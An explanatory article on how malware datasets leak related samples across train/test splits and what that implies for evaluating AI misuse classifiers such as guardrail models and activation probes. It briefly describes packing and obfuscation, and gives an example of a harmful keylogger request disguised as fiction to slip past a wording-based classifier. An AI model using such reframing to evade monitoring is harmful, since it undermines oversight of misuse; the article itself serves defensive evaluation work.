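# Splitting malware datasets by family, and what it implies for testing AI misuse classifiers

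## What are malware families, held-out tests and misuse classifiers?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom, or giving an outsider control of a computer. Most malware belongs to a family, a set of programs descended from one code base. Security companies and researchers train classifiers to tell malware from harmless programs, then test them on samples kept out of training. When the test samples are closely related to the training samples, a high score shows that the classifier recognises malware similar to its training data, but is a poor guide to how it will do on new kinds of malware. Many researchers therefore split their data by family, putting each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

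Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants use misuse classifiers to spot requests for help with cyberattacks and other harmful acts. Their datasets have a similar problem, because they often contain many versions of one request. Whether these tests should also split data by family depends partly on what counts as a family when the samples are sentences rather than programs.

### One code base, many files

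Attackers usually create new malware by adapting working code. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) defines a malware family as a group of programs derived from one code base and released as many variants. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) also counts programs made with a common builder as a family. A builder is a kit that generates finished malware to the user's settings.

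A variant is one member of a malware family. Two variants may do exactly the same thing but have different file hashes, the simplest test of whether files are identical. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single byte produces an unrelated string. An attacker can easily change the bytes of a working program in several ways. Recompiling the source code with other settings produces different machine code. Reconfiguring the program replaces values inside it, such as the address of the server it reports to. An obfuscator rewrites the code so that it looks different but behaves the same. *Detecting new obfuscated malware variants* (2024) lists renaming variables and functions, adding superfluous code and making control structures needlessly complex among the common techniques. Polymorphic malware alters its own code with each new infection.

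Packing is perhaps the most productive way to turn one program into many different files. A packer compresses or encrypts the main body of a program and attaches a short routine that restores it when the program runs. According to *SPAM* (2016), a study of malware analysis by signal processing, packers that encrypt usually use a different key each time, and hundreds of packers are available, some of them free. The packed file does the same thing as the original, but antivirus software that searches for fixed byte patterns no longer finds them. According to *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017), more than half of malware is packed, so many files with different hashes are the same version of the same program.

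This helps explain the high counts that security companies publish. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day for 2025, 7 percent more than the year before. The number of independently written programs behind those files must be far smaller. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018), which describes a large public dataset, gives the constant modification of files within a family as one of the main reasons for such volumes.

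### Family, type and threat actor

A malware type describes what a program does. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment, a worm copies itself across networks, and spyware collects information in secret. A malware family groups programs by shared descent. Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025), whose *RawMal-TF* dataset has both kinds of label, give the example of Emotet, which began as a banking trojan (a program that poses as something harmless to steal bank logins) and later acquired modules that let it spread by itself. Emotet remained one family, although its behaviour now fitted two types.

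Antivirus names usually contain both labels. Microsoft follows a scheme from the Computer Antivirus Research Organization that lists type, platform, family and variant, in that order. *SPAM* gives the example "PWS:Win32/Zbot.gen!AF", which denotes a password stealer for 32-bit Windows from the Zbot family. Microsoft assigns a new variant letter to each distinct version of a family. Researchers who build datasets tend to use "variant" more loosely, for any file in a family, and one lettered version can exist as many packed files.

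The boundaries between malware families are a matter of judgment. The German antivirus company G DATA (2019) acknowledges that there is no clear line between a derivative that starts a new family and one that is just another variant of the existing family. Vendors also give the same family different names, and researchers often use software to reconcile the vendors' labels.

A threat actor is the person or organisation behind an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, defines its groups cautiously, as clusters of activity that analysts track under a common name. It lists the groups' software separately, which is useful because several groups can share the same malware and one group can use several strains. The criminal group Carbanak uses malware of the same name, but Cobalt Group and FIN7, which analysts track separately, have used it too. The China-based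 group Cinnamon Tempest has deployed several strains of ransomware built on the leaked source code of another, Babuk. Splitting a dataset by actor would keep Cinnamon Tempest's strains together but could leave Carbanak malware on both sides of the split. Splitting by family would keep the Carbanak malware together but might separate the Babuk derivatives if the labeller counted them as several families.

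### Training, validation and test data

A classifier learns from labelled samples, such as programs that analysts have marked as malicious or harmless. Its developer cannot judge it on the same samples. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, explains, a model that merely repeated the labels from its training would get a perfect score but fail on anything new. The developer therefore fits the model on a training set, uses a separate validation set for choices such as which of several models to keep, and leaves a test set unused until the end. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, warns that the more decisions a developer bases on the same test data, the less confidence they can have in the results.

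The usual method is a random split. The researcher shuffles the samples and assigns, say, 80 percent to training and 20 percent to testing, regardless of how the samples are related. When data are scarce, the score from one split may be too high or too low by chance, so many researchers use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts of roughly equal size, called folds, train on k − 1 of them and test on the remaining one. They repeat this until each fold has been used once for testing, then report the average of the k scores. Five and ten are common values of k.

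Both methods rely on the assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same process and that knowing one gives no extra information about another. Scikit-learn illustrates how this assumption can fail with medical data in which each patient contributes several samples. A flexible model may learn features peculiar to individual patients. Neither a random split nor ordinary cross-validation will expose this, because both ignore which patient a sample came from, so most patients in the test data also appear in the training data. Assigning all of a patient's samples to the same fold solves the problem, because the test then measures how well the model does on patients who are absent from its training data.

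The same argument applies to malware families as to patients. A group-aware split puts each group of related samples, such as a family or the samples from one actor, entirely on one side of the split. Family leakage is the presence in the training data of relatives of the test samples. Holding out whole families suits malware detection, where the classifier decides whether a sample is malicious or harmless, but not family classification, where the classifier has to name the family and cannot learn a name without examples. For family classification, researchers can only keep near-duplicates from appearing on both sides of the split. Near-duplicates are samples that are identical or almost identical in the form that the classifier receives.

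### Recall, false positive rate, F1 and AUC

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 samples, 100 of them harmful, and that a classifier produces the following counts. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful samples that the classifier catches, TP / (TP + FN), here 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags, FP / (FP + TN), here 45 / 900 or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are harmful, TP / (TP + FP), here 80 / 125 or 64 percent. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

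F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the classifier labels correctly, is 93.5 percent in this example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90 percent. For this reason, Google advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare.

One weakness of F1 is that it changes with the proportion of harmful samples. If recall stays at 80 percent and the false positive rate at 5 percent, but only one sample in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 samples the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 4,995 harmless ones. Precision drops below 2 percent and F1 to 0.03, although the classifier is no worse than before. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) notes that numerous studies of malware detection report F1 scores of 0.99 and above. These scores are therefore hard to interpret without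 knowing the share of malware in the test set.

All these figures also depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each sample a score, and the developer decides how high a score must be before the system flags the sample. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds, so it does not depend on choosing one. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an AUC of 1.0 for perfect separation of the two classes and 0.5 for random scores. AUC equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful sample scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Two classifiers with the same AUC can still differ a good deal in recall at very low false positive rates, and a service with millions of harmless users has to keep its false positive rate very low.

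### Three kinds of misuse classifier

Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue that this training is not yet robust enough to rely on, and that developers also need monitoring. A misuse classifier does this monitoring by labelling a request, a conversation or a model's output as harmful or harmless. Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. In Kramár and colleagues' data, for example, a question about how to carry out an SQL injection (an attack that slips database commands into a website's input fields) counts as harmful, while a request to explain how intruders exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax counts as harmless.

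A guardrail model is a separate language model that developers fine-tune as a misuse classifier by continuing its training on texts labelled harmful or harmless. This training changes the model's own parameters. The model takes the text itself as input.

A probe is far smaller. As a language model processes a request, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. A probe takes these activations as its input. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues describe, a linear probe, the activations come from one layer in the middle of the model. The probe multiplies each token's activations x by a list of weights w and averages the results over the n tokens of the request:

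score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The system adds a constant to the probe's weighted sum of the monitored model's activations, rescales the result to a number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with a threshold the developers set on validation data. Training on labelled examples sets only the weights and the constant, and doesn't change the monitored model. Since that model already computes its activations, running a probe takes almost no extra computation.

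A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions along with the text it has to judge. It needs no labelled training set. Its performance depends on its general training and the wording of the instructions, which developers can revise after trying them on examples. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative prompts and saw no significant improvement.

This difference affects what a split can control. The developer of a guardrail model or a probe has the labelled training examples and can compare the test set with them. A prompted model has no such examples, but public test requests may still have been in the text it was pretrained on. The same is true of the language model underneath a guardrail or a probe.

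### A file, a request and their relatives

Larson and Leach describe two Android apps with identical code that differ only in a version string and in the signing certificate, which identifies the publisher. Their SHA-256 hashes differ, so a researcher who removes duplicates by file hash keeps both. The classifiers in this study receive a program's code as an image, with each byte as one grey pixel, and the two apps produce the same image. Under a random 80/20 split, if one app lands in the test set, the other has an 80 percent chance of landing in the training set, in which case the classifier is tested on an image whose label it was given in training. If a test file has three such relatives, the chance that at least one is in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Larson and Leach found a real pair of this kind on opposite sides of the published split of MalNet-Tiny, a benchmark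 of Android malware images.

A random split can also put a harmful request in the training set and its paraphrase in the test set, as readily as it separates the two apps. Suppose one user asks for a program that records everything typed on an ex-partner's laptop and emails the log every night. Another user, who claims to be writing a novel, asks for working code that a character would use to capture her former boyfriend's keystrokes and send them to her inbox. The second request is the first with a fictional wrapper, but no hash or exact comparison would link the two texts. The two apps give the classifier the same input twice, whereas these requests do not. How much the first request helps the classifier with the second depends on whether it has learned to recognise the aim or only the wording.

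## How do variants on both sides of a split raise the score?

Accuracy is an average over the test samples. Some of those samples have relatives in the training data and some do not, and a classifier may do much better on the first sort. Let λ be the share of test samples with a relative in training, a_L the accuracy on these leaked samples, and a_C the accuracy on the remaining, clean ones. Then

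measured accuracy = λ·a_L + (1 − λ)·a_C

Anyone who wants to know how the classifier will do on new families needs a_C. The measured score exceeds it by

measured accuracy − a_C = λ·(a_L − a_C)

The inflation depends on how many test samples have relatives in training and on how much those relatives help. If a_L and a_C are close, even a high λ raises the score only slightly. In Malimg, a dataset of malware images, Larson and Leach found that about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, yet accuracy stayed at about 99 percent when they removed the duplicates.

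The formula is exact for accuracy, and for recall if λ counts only harmful samples. It is only a rough guide for F1 and AUC, which are not averages over samples, though it seems fairly good for F1. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common errors in security research with language models, added growing portions of the test set to the training data of models that detect security flaws in code. F1 rose almost linearly with the leaked share.

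Leakage may not account for the whole gap between a_L and a_C. Large families have more members on both sides of a split, but they may also be easier to recognise. A fair comparison therefore needs leaked and clean samples of similar difficulty, or a second classifier trained without the leaked samples' relatives.

### How leakage can reverse a ranking

Leakage can raise some classifiers' scores more than others, so researchers cannot count on the scores to choose between them. The following invented figures illustrate this.

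| Classifier | a_L | a_C | Measured at λ = 0.8 | Measured at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.932 | 0.729 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.912 | 0.814 |

B scores ten points higher on test samples with no relatives in training, but A has the higher overall score whenever more than two thirds of the test samples do have relatives there. A random split of a dataset with large families can easily exceed that share.

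Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) describe a real reversal from their own research in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*. They compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with a neural network that reads a graph of the calls an app makes. They tested both on eight successive sets of apps, always training on older apps. Even so, often more than half of the test apps were identical or almost identical to a training app in the form that one of the classifiers received.

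On the complete test data, the random forest had the higher F1 in all eight periods. After Liu and colleagues removed the leaked apps, the neural network had the higher F1 in seven. In the first period, removing those apps reduced the random forest's recall from 84 to 27 percent and the network's from 83 to 60 percent. When they re-ran another team's comparison in the same way, however, that team's method still performed best, although scores fell.

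### Near-copies, family marks and leaked choices

A relative in the training data can raise the score in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest way is through recall of a near-copy. A program that finds the most similar training sample and repeats its label would do very well on leaked samples, and perhaps no better than guessing on new ones. Large models can memorise in much the same way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports two cases involving HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. When asked to solve one problem, the language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then produced the next problems of the test set in order. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, reproduced 9.1 percent of the test items with their reference answers. Removing near-duplicates from one side of the split prevents this kind of recall, as long as the researcher can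 see all the training data.

A classifier can also learn features specific to one family. Suppose every variant of a family uses the same unusual encryption routine. The classifier may learn to treat that routine as a sign of malware, and will then recognise variants that don't closely resemble any single training file. This helps while attackers keep releasing that family, but not with families that lack the routine. Removing near-duplicates leaves the shared routine on both sides of the split, so only a group-aware split will show how much the classifier relies on it.

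Models that look for security flaws face a similar problem with software projects, because code from one project tends to share names, libraries and coding style. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a dataset of about 30,600 Java methods from more than 700 projects, includes a random split and a split that keeps each project on one side. Switching from the random split to the project split reproduced a gap of 15 to 40 F1 points that earlier researchers had found. Some of that gap may come from copied methods, so it probably overstates the effect of shared names, libraries and style alone.

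The third way is through the developer's choices. If the validation set contains relatives of the training samples, its harmful samples get high scores, and the developer can set a high threshold and still see excellent recall. Harmful samples from new families will score lower, so more of them will fall below the threshold. The same validation set also favours whichever model memorises best. Here the leakage makes the classifier itself worse, which a clean test would reveal. Yadav and Wilson (2025) point out in *R+R* that repeated samples within the validation set can also make training stop too early or run too long, since the same few samples count many times.

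The problem is worse when the choices draw on the test samples or their relatives, because this can raise accuracy even on test samples with no relative in the training set. That inflates a_C itself, so the formula cannot reveal it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 60 samples, 10,000 variables and labels unrelated to the variables. Picking the variables that best matched all 60 labels before cross-validating the classifier gave 93.3 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 51.7 percent, about what guessing would achieve, when the variables were picked afresh within each training portion.

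*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) recommends nested cross-validation for this problem. The developer makes the choices in an inner round of cross-validation, using only the training folds, then measures the result in an outer round on samples that weren't used to make them. For malware, both rounds would have to keep each family on one side of the split. A developer who separates training from test families, but then splits the training samples at random for validation, still has the threshold problem.

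### Duplicated code in models of code

Programmers often copy files from one project to another, so collections of code from the hosting site GitHub contain many near-duplicates. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, gave the first general treatment of what this does to test scores. The bias formula in that paper has the same shape as the one above:

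measured score = (1 − d)·f̄ + d·β

Here d is the share of samples that are surplus copies, f̄ is the average score over distinct samples, and β is the average score over the surplus copies. The formula describes the effect of counting some samples several times, which is separate from the overlap with the training data that λ describes.

Allamanis measured duplication in ten public datasets by comparing the names and literal values in their files. Although the datasets' creators had already taken steps to remove exact copies, near-duplicates made up 4.7 to 68.7 percent of the samples. Under a random 60/40 split, 5.7 to 77.8 percent of the test samples would have a duplicate in the training set.

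Allamanis measured the effect by training models on data with duplicates, then scoring each model on test files with and without duplicates in the training set. Each comparison used the same model, so a smaller or different training set could not explain the difference in scores.

| Task | Measure | With duplicates | Without | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token of code | accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% | −10.9% |
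| Same task, programmer-chosen names only | accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% | −51.4% |
| Naming variables | accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | −37.4% |
| Naming functions | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% | −12.3% |

Duplicates inflate the score most for names, because a particular name seldom occurs outside copies of the same file, so a model must rely mostly on memory to predict it. A model can learn to predict punctuation and common keywords from any code. In the earlier formula, λ is the same for both, but the gap between a_L and a_C is larger for names.

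Allamanis also found that the gap widened as the next-token model grew. Larger models had more capacity to memorise duplicates, so a comparison on duplicated data could favour them unfairly. One suggested check is to include a simple nearest-neighbour method in every comparison. If it does surprisingly well against more sophisticated models, the data may contain many duplicates.

Later results complicate the link between model size and memorisation. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied detectors of passwords and keys left in source code. In the standard dataset for this task, 69.3 percent of samples had an exact copy and another 8.7 percent had a near-copy. They scored the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of true and false positives and negatives and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A random forest's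 MCC fell from 0.89 with all duplicates to 0.77 without exact ones, and to 0.65 on samples with no duplicates. GraphCodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on millions of functions, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 and then 0.90 on the same tests. The last test also used a different training set, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Still, in both this study and Liu and colleagues', the random forest lost more than the neural network. Size may predict memorisation among models of the same design, but it is a poor guide when comparing different designs.

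Some of the largest drops in score are in the automatic repair of security flaws. Yadav and Wilson re-examined VulRepair, a model with a published accuracy of 44 percent, where a repair counts only if it matches the reference exactly. Their replication reached 40.4 percent. Accuracy fell to 13.2 percent when they removed the shared samples from the test set, and to 8.9 percent when they removed them from the training set instead, which left the model less training data. About half of the distinct test samples had a copy in training. Putting these figures into the formula suggests that VulRepair repaired roughly two thirds of the leaked samples. UniXcoder went from narrowly the best of four models in the replication to last in the test with the smaller training set.

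Researchers have been slow to act on such findings. According to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), 54 of the 90 datasets to which the question applies report no effective guard against leakage. Removing duplicates can also greatly shrink a dataset. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) cleaned a pool of seven datasets, which reduced the number of pairs of flawed and corrected code from 304,726 to 100,745.

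### Leakage from pretraining

Test samples can also leak through a model's pretraining data. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether their pretraining data included part of the later test data. This exposure made little difference after full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters. On translating Java into C#, for instance, the exposed model scored 87.6 and the other 87.4 on a text-similarity scale that runs to 100. With prefix tuning, which trains a small addition and leaves the original parameters fixed, the scores were 70.0 and 58.8. Full fine-tuning probably overwrites some of what the model memorised. A probe leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it may be more affected by pretraining leakage than a fully fine-tuned guardrail model.

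Even a small λ can raise the score noticeably. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the public pretraining data of the StarCoder models for samples from 83 software benchmarks. On average, it found 4.8 percent of the Python samples, 2.8 percent of the Java samples and 0.7 percent of the C and C++ samples. But on APPS, a set of programming problems with 10.8 percent leakage, StarCoder-7B solved leaked problems at 4.9 times the rate of the others. By the formula, this would make the overall score about 1.4 times the score on clean problems. Popular problems may be both easier and more likely to leak, in which case memorisation explains only part of the difference.

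### Leakage in other sciences

These problems are common across fields that use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers.

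Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Duplicates belong to one type, and dependence between training and test samples, such as proteins from the same family, belongs to another. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. That research had other types of leakage, such as using test data to fill in missing values. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models lost almost all of their advantage.

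They do not count dependence between training and test samples as leakage, however, if the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. Allamanis makes a similar point about tools that restore readable names in obfuscated web code. These tools regularly process the same libraries again, so their tests should include duplicates. An antivirus product also regularly encounters variants of known families. If these variants made up 80 percent of the samples it classified, classifier A in the example above would make fewer mistakes than B.

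Liu and colleagues reject this argument for their own case, because antivirus software already has simpler ways to recognise known malware, such as signatures. To check, they built a detector that first looks for close matches among the training apps. If it finds any, it uses their majority label; otherwise it uses the trained classifier. With this lookup added, the neural network beat the random forest on the complete test data as well.

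## How much of the reported accuracy comes from near-duplicates?

The number of test samples that count as leaked depends on what researchers compare. Some apps are different files with the same code. Others have different code but the same summary, so a classifier that receives only the summary can't distinguish them.

### File hashes and content hashes

Curators of malware datasets usually remove repeats by file hash, which covers the whole file. A content hash covers only part of it, ideally the part that reaches the classifier. In *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for duplicates in widely used collections of Android malware whose curators had already removed repeated files. They compared the apps by compiled code, by the sequence of operations in that code, and by the sequence of calls to Android's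 own functions. Each comparison left fewer distinct apps.

| Dataset | Files | Distinct compiled code | Distinct operation sequences | Distinct call sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 5,560 | 3,559 | 2,859 | 2,646 |
| AMD | 24,553 | 19,205 | 12,863 | 11,735 |
| RmvDroid | 9,133 | 8,893 | 6,122 | 5,453 |

In Drebin, 128 apps with different file hashes had the same compiled code. In Drebin's FakeInstaller family, 82 percent of the apps had the same compiled code as another app, compared with 0.3 percent in the Plankton family. In AMD's Mecor family, 0.3 percent of the apps shared their compiled code with another app, but 98 percent shared their sequence of operations.

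Larson and Leach compared malware images by their pixel content. In MalNet-Tiny, no two files have the same hash, yet 14.9 percent of the test images match a training image pixel for pixel. Exact content hashes can also miss many near-duplicates. In a random split of AndroDex, another Android benchmark, 44.3 percent of the test images had an exact or near-duplicate in the training set, and removing the exact copies would lower that figure by only 32.3 percentage points.

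Content hashes show that 17,317 of the roughly one million programs in the MaleX benchmark have the same image as at least one program with the opposite label (malware or harmless). No classifier that sees only the image could label all of these programs correctly.

### Ten benchmarks of malware images

Papers on classifying malware from images routinely report accuracies of 97 to 99 percent. Larson and Leach audited ten benchmarks for this task. They gave each image a 64-bit perceptual hash, which changes little when the image changes little, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their hashes differed by at most four bits.

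In the eight benchmarks where leakage was measurable, between 14.6 and 50.6 percent of the test images had an exact or near duplicate in the training set. The highest figure comes from the published split of MaleVis, so it affects every paper that uses that split. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, the equivalent figures are 3.3 and 10 percent.

The amount of duplication depended partly on which bytes the images show. Dumpware10 images show a program's memory while it runs, which differs even between samples of one family, and the benchmark has no exact duplicates. Virus-MNIST images show only the first kilobyte of each file. Many programs begin the same way, and 35.7 percent of these images have an exact copy.

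To measure the effect of near-duplicates, Larson and Leach trained image classifiers on the seven benchmarks small enough for repeated runs. They compared a random 80/20 split, which they call naive, with a deduplicated split, which keeps one image from each set of near-duplicates before dividing the data. Both splits left the same families in the training and test sets, so the drop in accuracy reflects near-duplicates and leaves out whatever a classifier gains from more distant relatives.

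| Benchmark | Test images with a duplicate in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, deduplicated split | Drop | Gap between leaked and clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 5.6 ± 6.2 |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 5.6 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 4.8 ± 1.8 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 ± 2.0 | 14.4 ± 5.5 |
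| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 ± 2.5 | 20.4 ± 12.9 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 | 20.8 ± 1.2 |
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 ± 2.2 | 32.9 ± 4.5 |

These results are for ResNet-50, one of three neural networks in the study. The other two had similar drops, with wider margins of error on AndroDex and MOTIF. Drops and gaps are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals, and are calculated from unrounded figures. The leakage figures for Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny use their published splits.

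The last column comes from a different comparison. Within a single random split, Larson and Leach compared the classifier's accuracy on test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set (leaked images) with its accuracy on those that had none (clean images). The same trained classifier labelled both groups, so the size of the training set could not affect the result. Leaked images might belong to easier families, so they reweighted the clean images to match the leaked images' mix of families. The gap remained large on four benchmarks and small but clear on AndroDex.

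The two methods agree fairly well. For the published split of MalNet-Tiny, multiplying the 22-point gap by the 36.2 percent leakage gives an inflation of about 8 points, close to the 8.4 measured by retraining. The same calculation gives 8 points for the published split of MaleVis, within the margin of error of the measured 6.1, and 2 points for AndroDex, somewhat less than the measured 3.7.

Larson and Leach observe that the benchmarks with substantial leakage are the ones that lost accuracy, but Malimg, with almost as much leakage as MalNet-Tiny, doesn't fit this pattern. This is probably because Malimg is easy to classify, so leaked images can raise accuracy only a little. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, reached 98.4 percent on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

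### Ruling out a smaller training set

Deduplication shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. It removed 58 percent of the images in MaleVis. As a control, Larson and Leach first kept the deduplicated test set and drew a training set at random from all the other images, matching the size of the deduplicated training set. This control was inconclusive because the random training set contained fewer distinct images, which should lower accuracy, but could also contain copies of test images, which should raise it. On MaleVis, the control classifier scored 85.2 percent, five points below the classifier trained on deduplicated images.

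A further experiment separated the effect of removing near-duplicates of test images from the effect of a smaller training set. The researchers removed every near-duplicate of a test image from the pool, then trained on either one image from each set of near-duplicates or the same number of random images, which included duplicates. Including duplicates never improved accuracy significantly, and on MaleVis it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. Training on the whole remaining pool, which had up to 2.3 times as many images, gave accuracy within 1.3 points of the deduplicated result on all five benchmarks that had lost accuracy. On MalNet-Tiny, the whole pool gave 70.0 percent, still far below the random split's 78.7 percent. Adding more copies of the same programs did not restore the lost accuracy, so the smaller training set did not cause the loss.

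Deduplication also changes the test set. In one MaleVis run, the share of harmless software in the test images rose from 12.9 to 29.4 percent, and the classifiers were less accurate on these images than on the malware. This shift may account for part of the drop on MaleVis. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, also fell clearly on the same five benchmarks, by 4 to 15 points. The comparison of leaked and clean images, which holds the mix of families constant, also suggests that the shift is not the full explanation.

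Simple methods lost the most accuracy. On those five benchmarks, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the perceptual hashes lost 17 to 34 points, and boosted decision trees lost 7 to 18. The neural networks had evidently learned to do more than match near-duplicates.

AndroDex contains each program in two versions that look different, the original and an obfuscated one. When Larson and Leach trained on the originals and tested on the obfuscated versions, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 79.2 percent. No test image exactly matched a training image, but the original of every test program was in the training set. Testing on obfuscated programs whose originals were left out of training would show how much of the remaining accuracy depended on those originals.

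### Splitting by date

MOTIF records the month each sample first appeared. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the samples that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on 299 later ones. They compared it with classifiers trained and tested on random splits with the same number of samples from each family. Accuracy was 20.6 percent on the date split and 45.4 percent on the random splits.

The 25-point difference between the random splits and the date split combines two effects. Only 2.3 percent of the test images in the date split had a near-duplicate in training, compared with about 18 percent in the random splits. The test malware in the date split was also newer than anything in the training data, and families change over time. Deduplication alone lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on MOTIF, which suggests that the newer malware accounts for more than half of the difference, although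 the two experiments used different amounts of data.

### The same programs as images and as features

MOTIF can also be used to test directly how the form of the input affects duplication. It includes the programs themselves and a standard set of 2,381 features computed from each file without running it, so Larson and Leach could train classifiers on both forms of the same samples, using the same folds.

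Near-duplicates were more common when the samples were represented as images (19.7 percent had one) than as feature vectors (2.2 percent). The researchers had to judge similarity differently for the two formats, but exact copies, which need no such judgment, were also more common among the images, at 2.2 percent compared with 0.1 percent. Deduplication lowered the image classifier's accuracy by 10.5 points and did not lower the feature classifier's. MOTIF's creators had already removed duplicates from the collection, so converting the programs to images must have created most of the new ones. Shared headers, packing routines and padding produce nearly identical patches of image.

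Deduplicating the feature vectors could hardly have changed the score, because there were so few near-duplicates to remove. Variants of the same family with somewhat different features remained in both the training and test sets, and the classifier may still have benefited from them.

MaleX shows a similar effect on a much larger scale. It provides two images of each program, one showing its bytes and the other showing how often each pair of bytes occurs together. Exact copies make up 13.3 percent of the byte images and 6.4 percent of the byte-pair images.

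The form of the input can also distort a score, even without duplicates. To turn a program into an image, a benchmark's creators choose how many bytes go in each row, which sets the image's width. Larson and Leach trained classifiers on Dumpware10 images of one width and tested them on images of the same programs at another width. Accuracy fell by 20.5 points, although the bytes were unchanged. Dumpware10 had the least leakage of the benchmarks, so passing a check for duplicates doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned something about malware.

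### Android apps with identical features

If images were the whole problem, classifiers that work from feature lists would be safe. Two studies of Android malware show otherwise.

Canto, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Viés Avaliativo e Generalização Comprometida*, examined seven public datasets that describe each app by a list of features, mainly the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. They trained three standard classifiers and tested them first on a random 20 percent of all the apps, and then only on unique apps, meaning those whose exact feature list no other app shared. The table gives the random forest's recall on three datasets that the researchers chose to represent the range of results.

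| Dataset | Features per app | Apps with an identical counterpart | Recall, all test apps | Recall, unique test apps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | 166 | 90% | 78.3% | 19.5% |
| Drebin-215 | 215 | 67% | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| DefenseDroid | 2,877 | 40% | 90.8% | 90.3% |

On Adroit, the classifier caught four in five malicious apps in the ordinary test but only one in five among the unique apps. Leakage is probably not the only reason for the drop. Apps with no counterpart are by definition unusual and may be harder to classify under any split. When Canto and colleagues trained and tested only on unique apps, the random forest's recall on Adroit was 7 percent, so a list of permissions may not contain enough information to classify these apps.

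Removing duplicates also changed the mix of malicious and harmless apps, which affects precision but not recall. In DefenseDroid, 64 percent of the unique apps are malicious, compared with 50 percent of all apps. That may be why the random forest's precision rose from 93 to 96 percent when the researchers tested it on unique apps.

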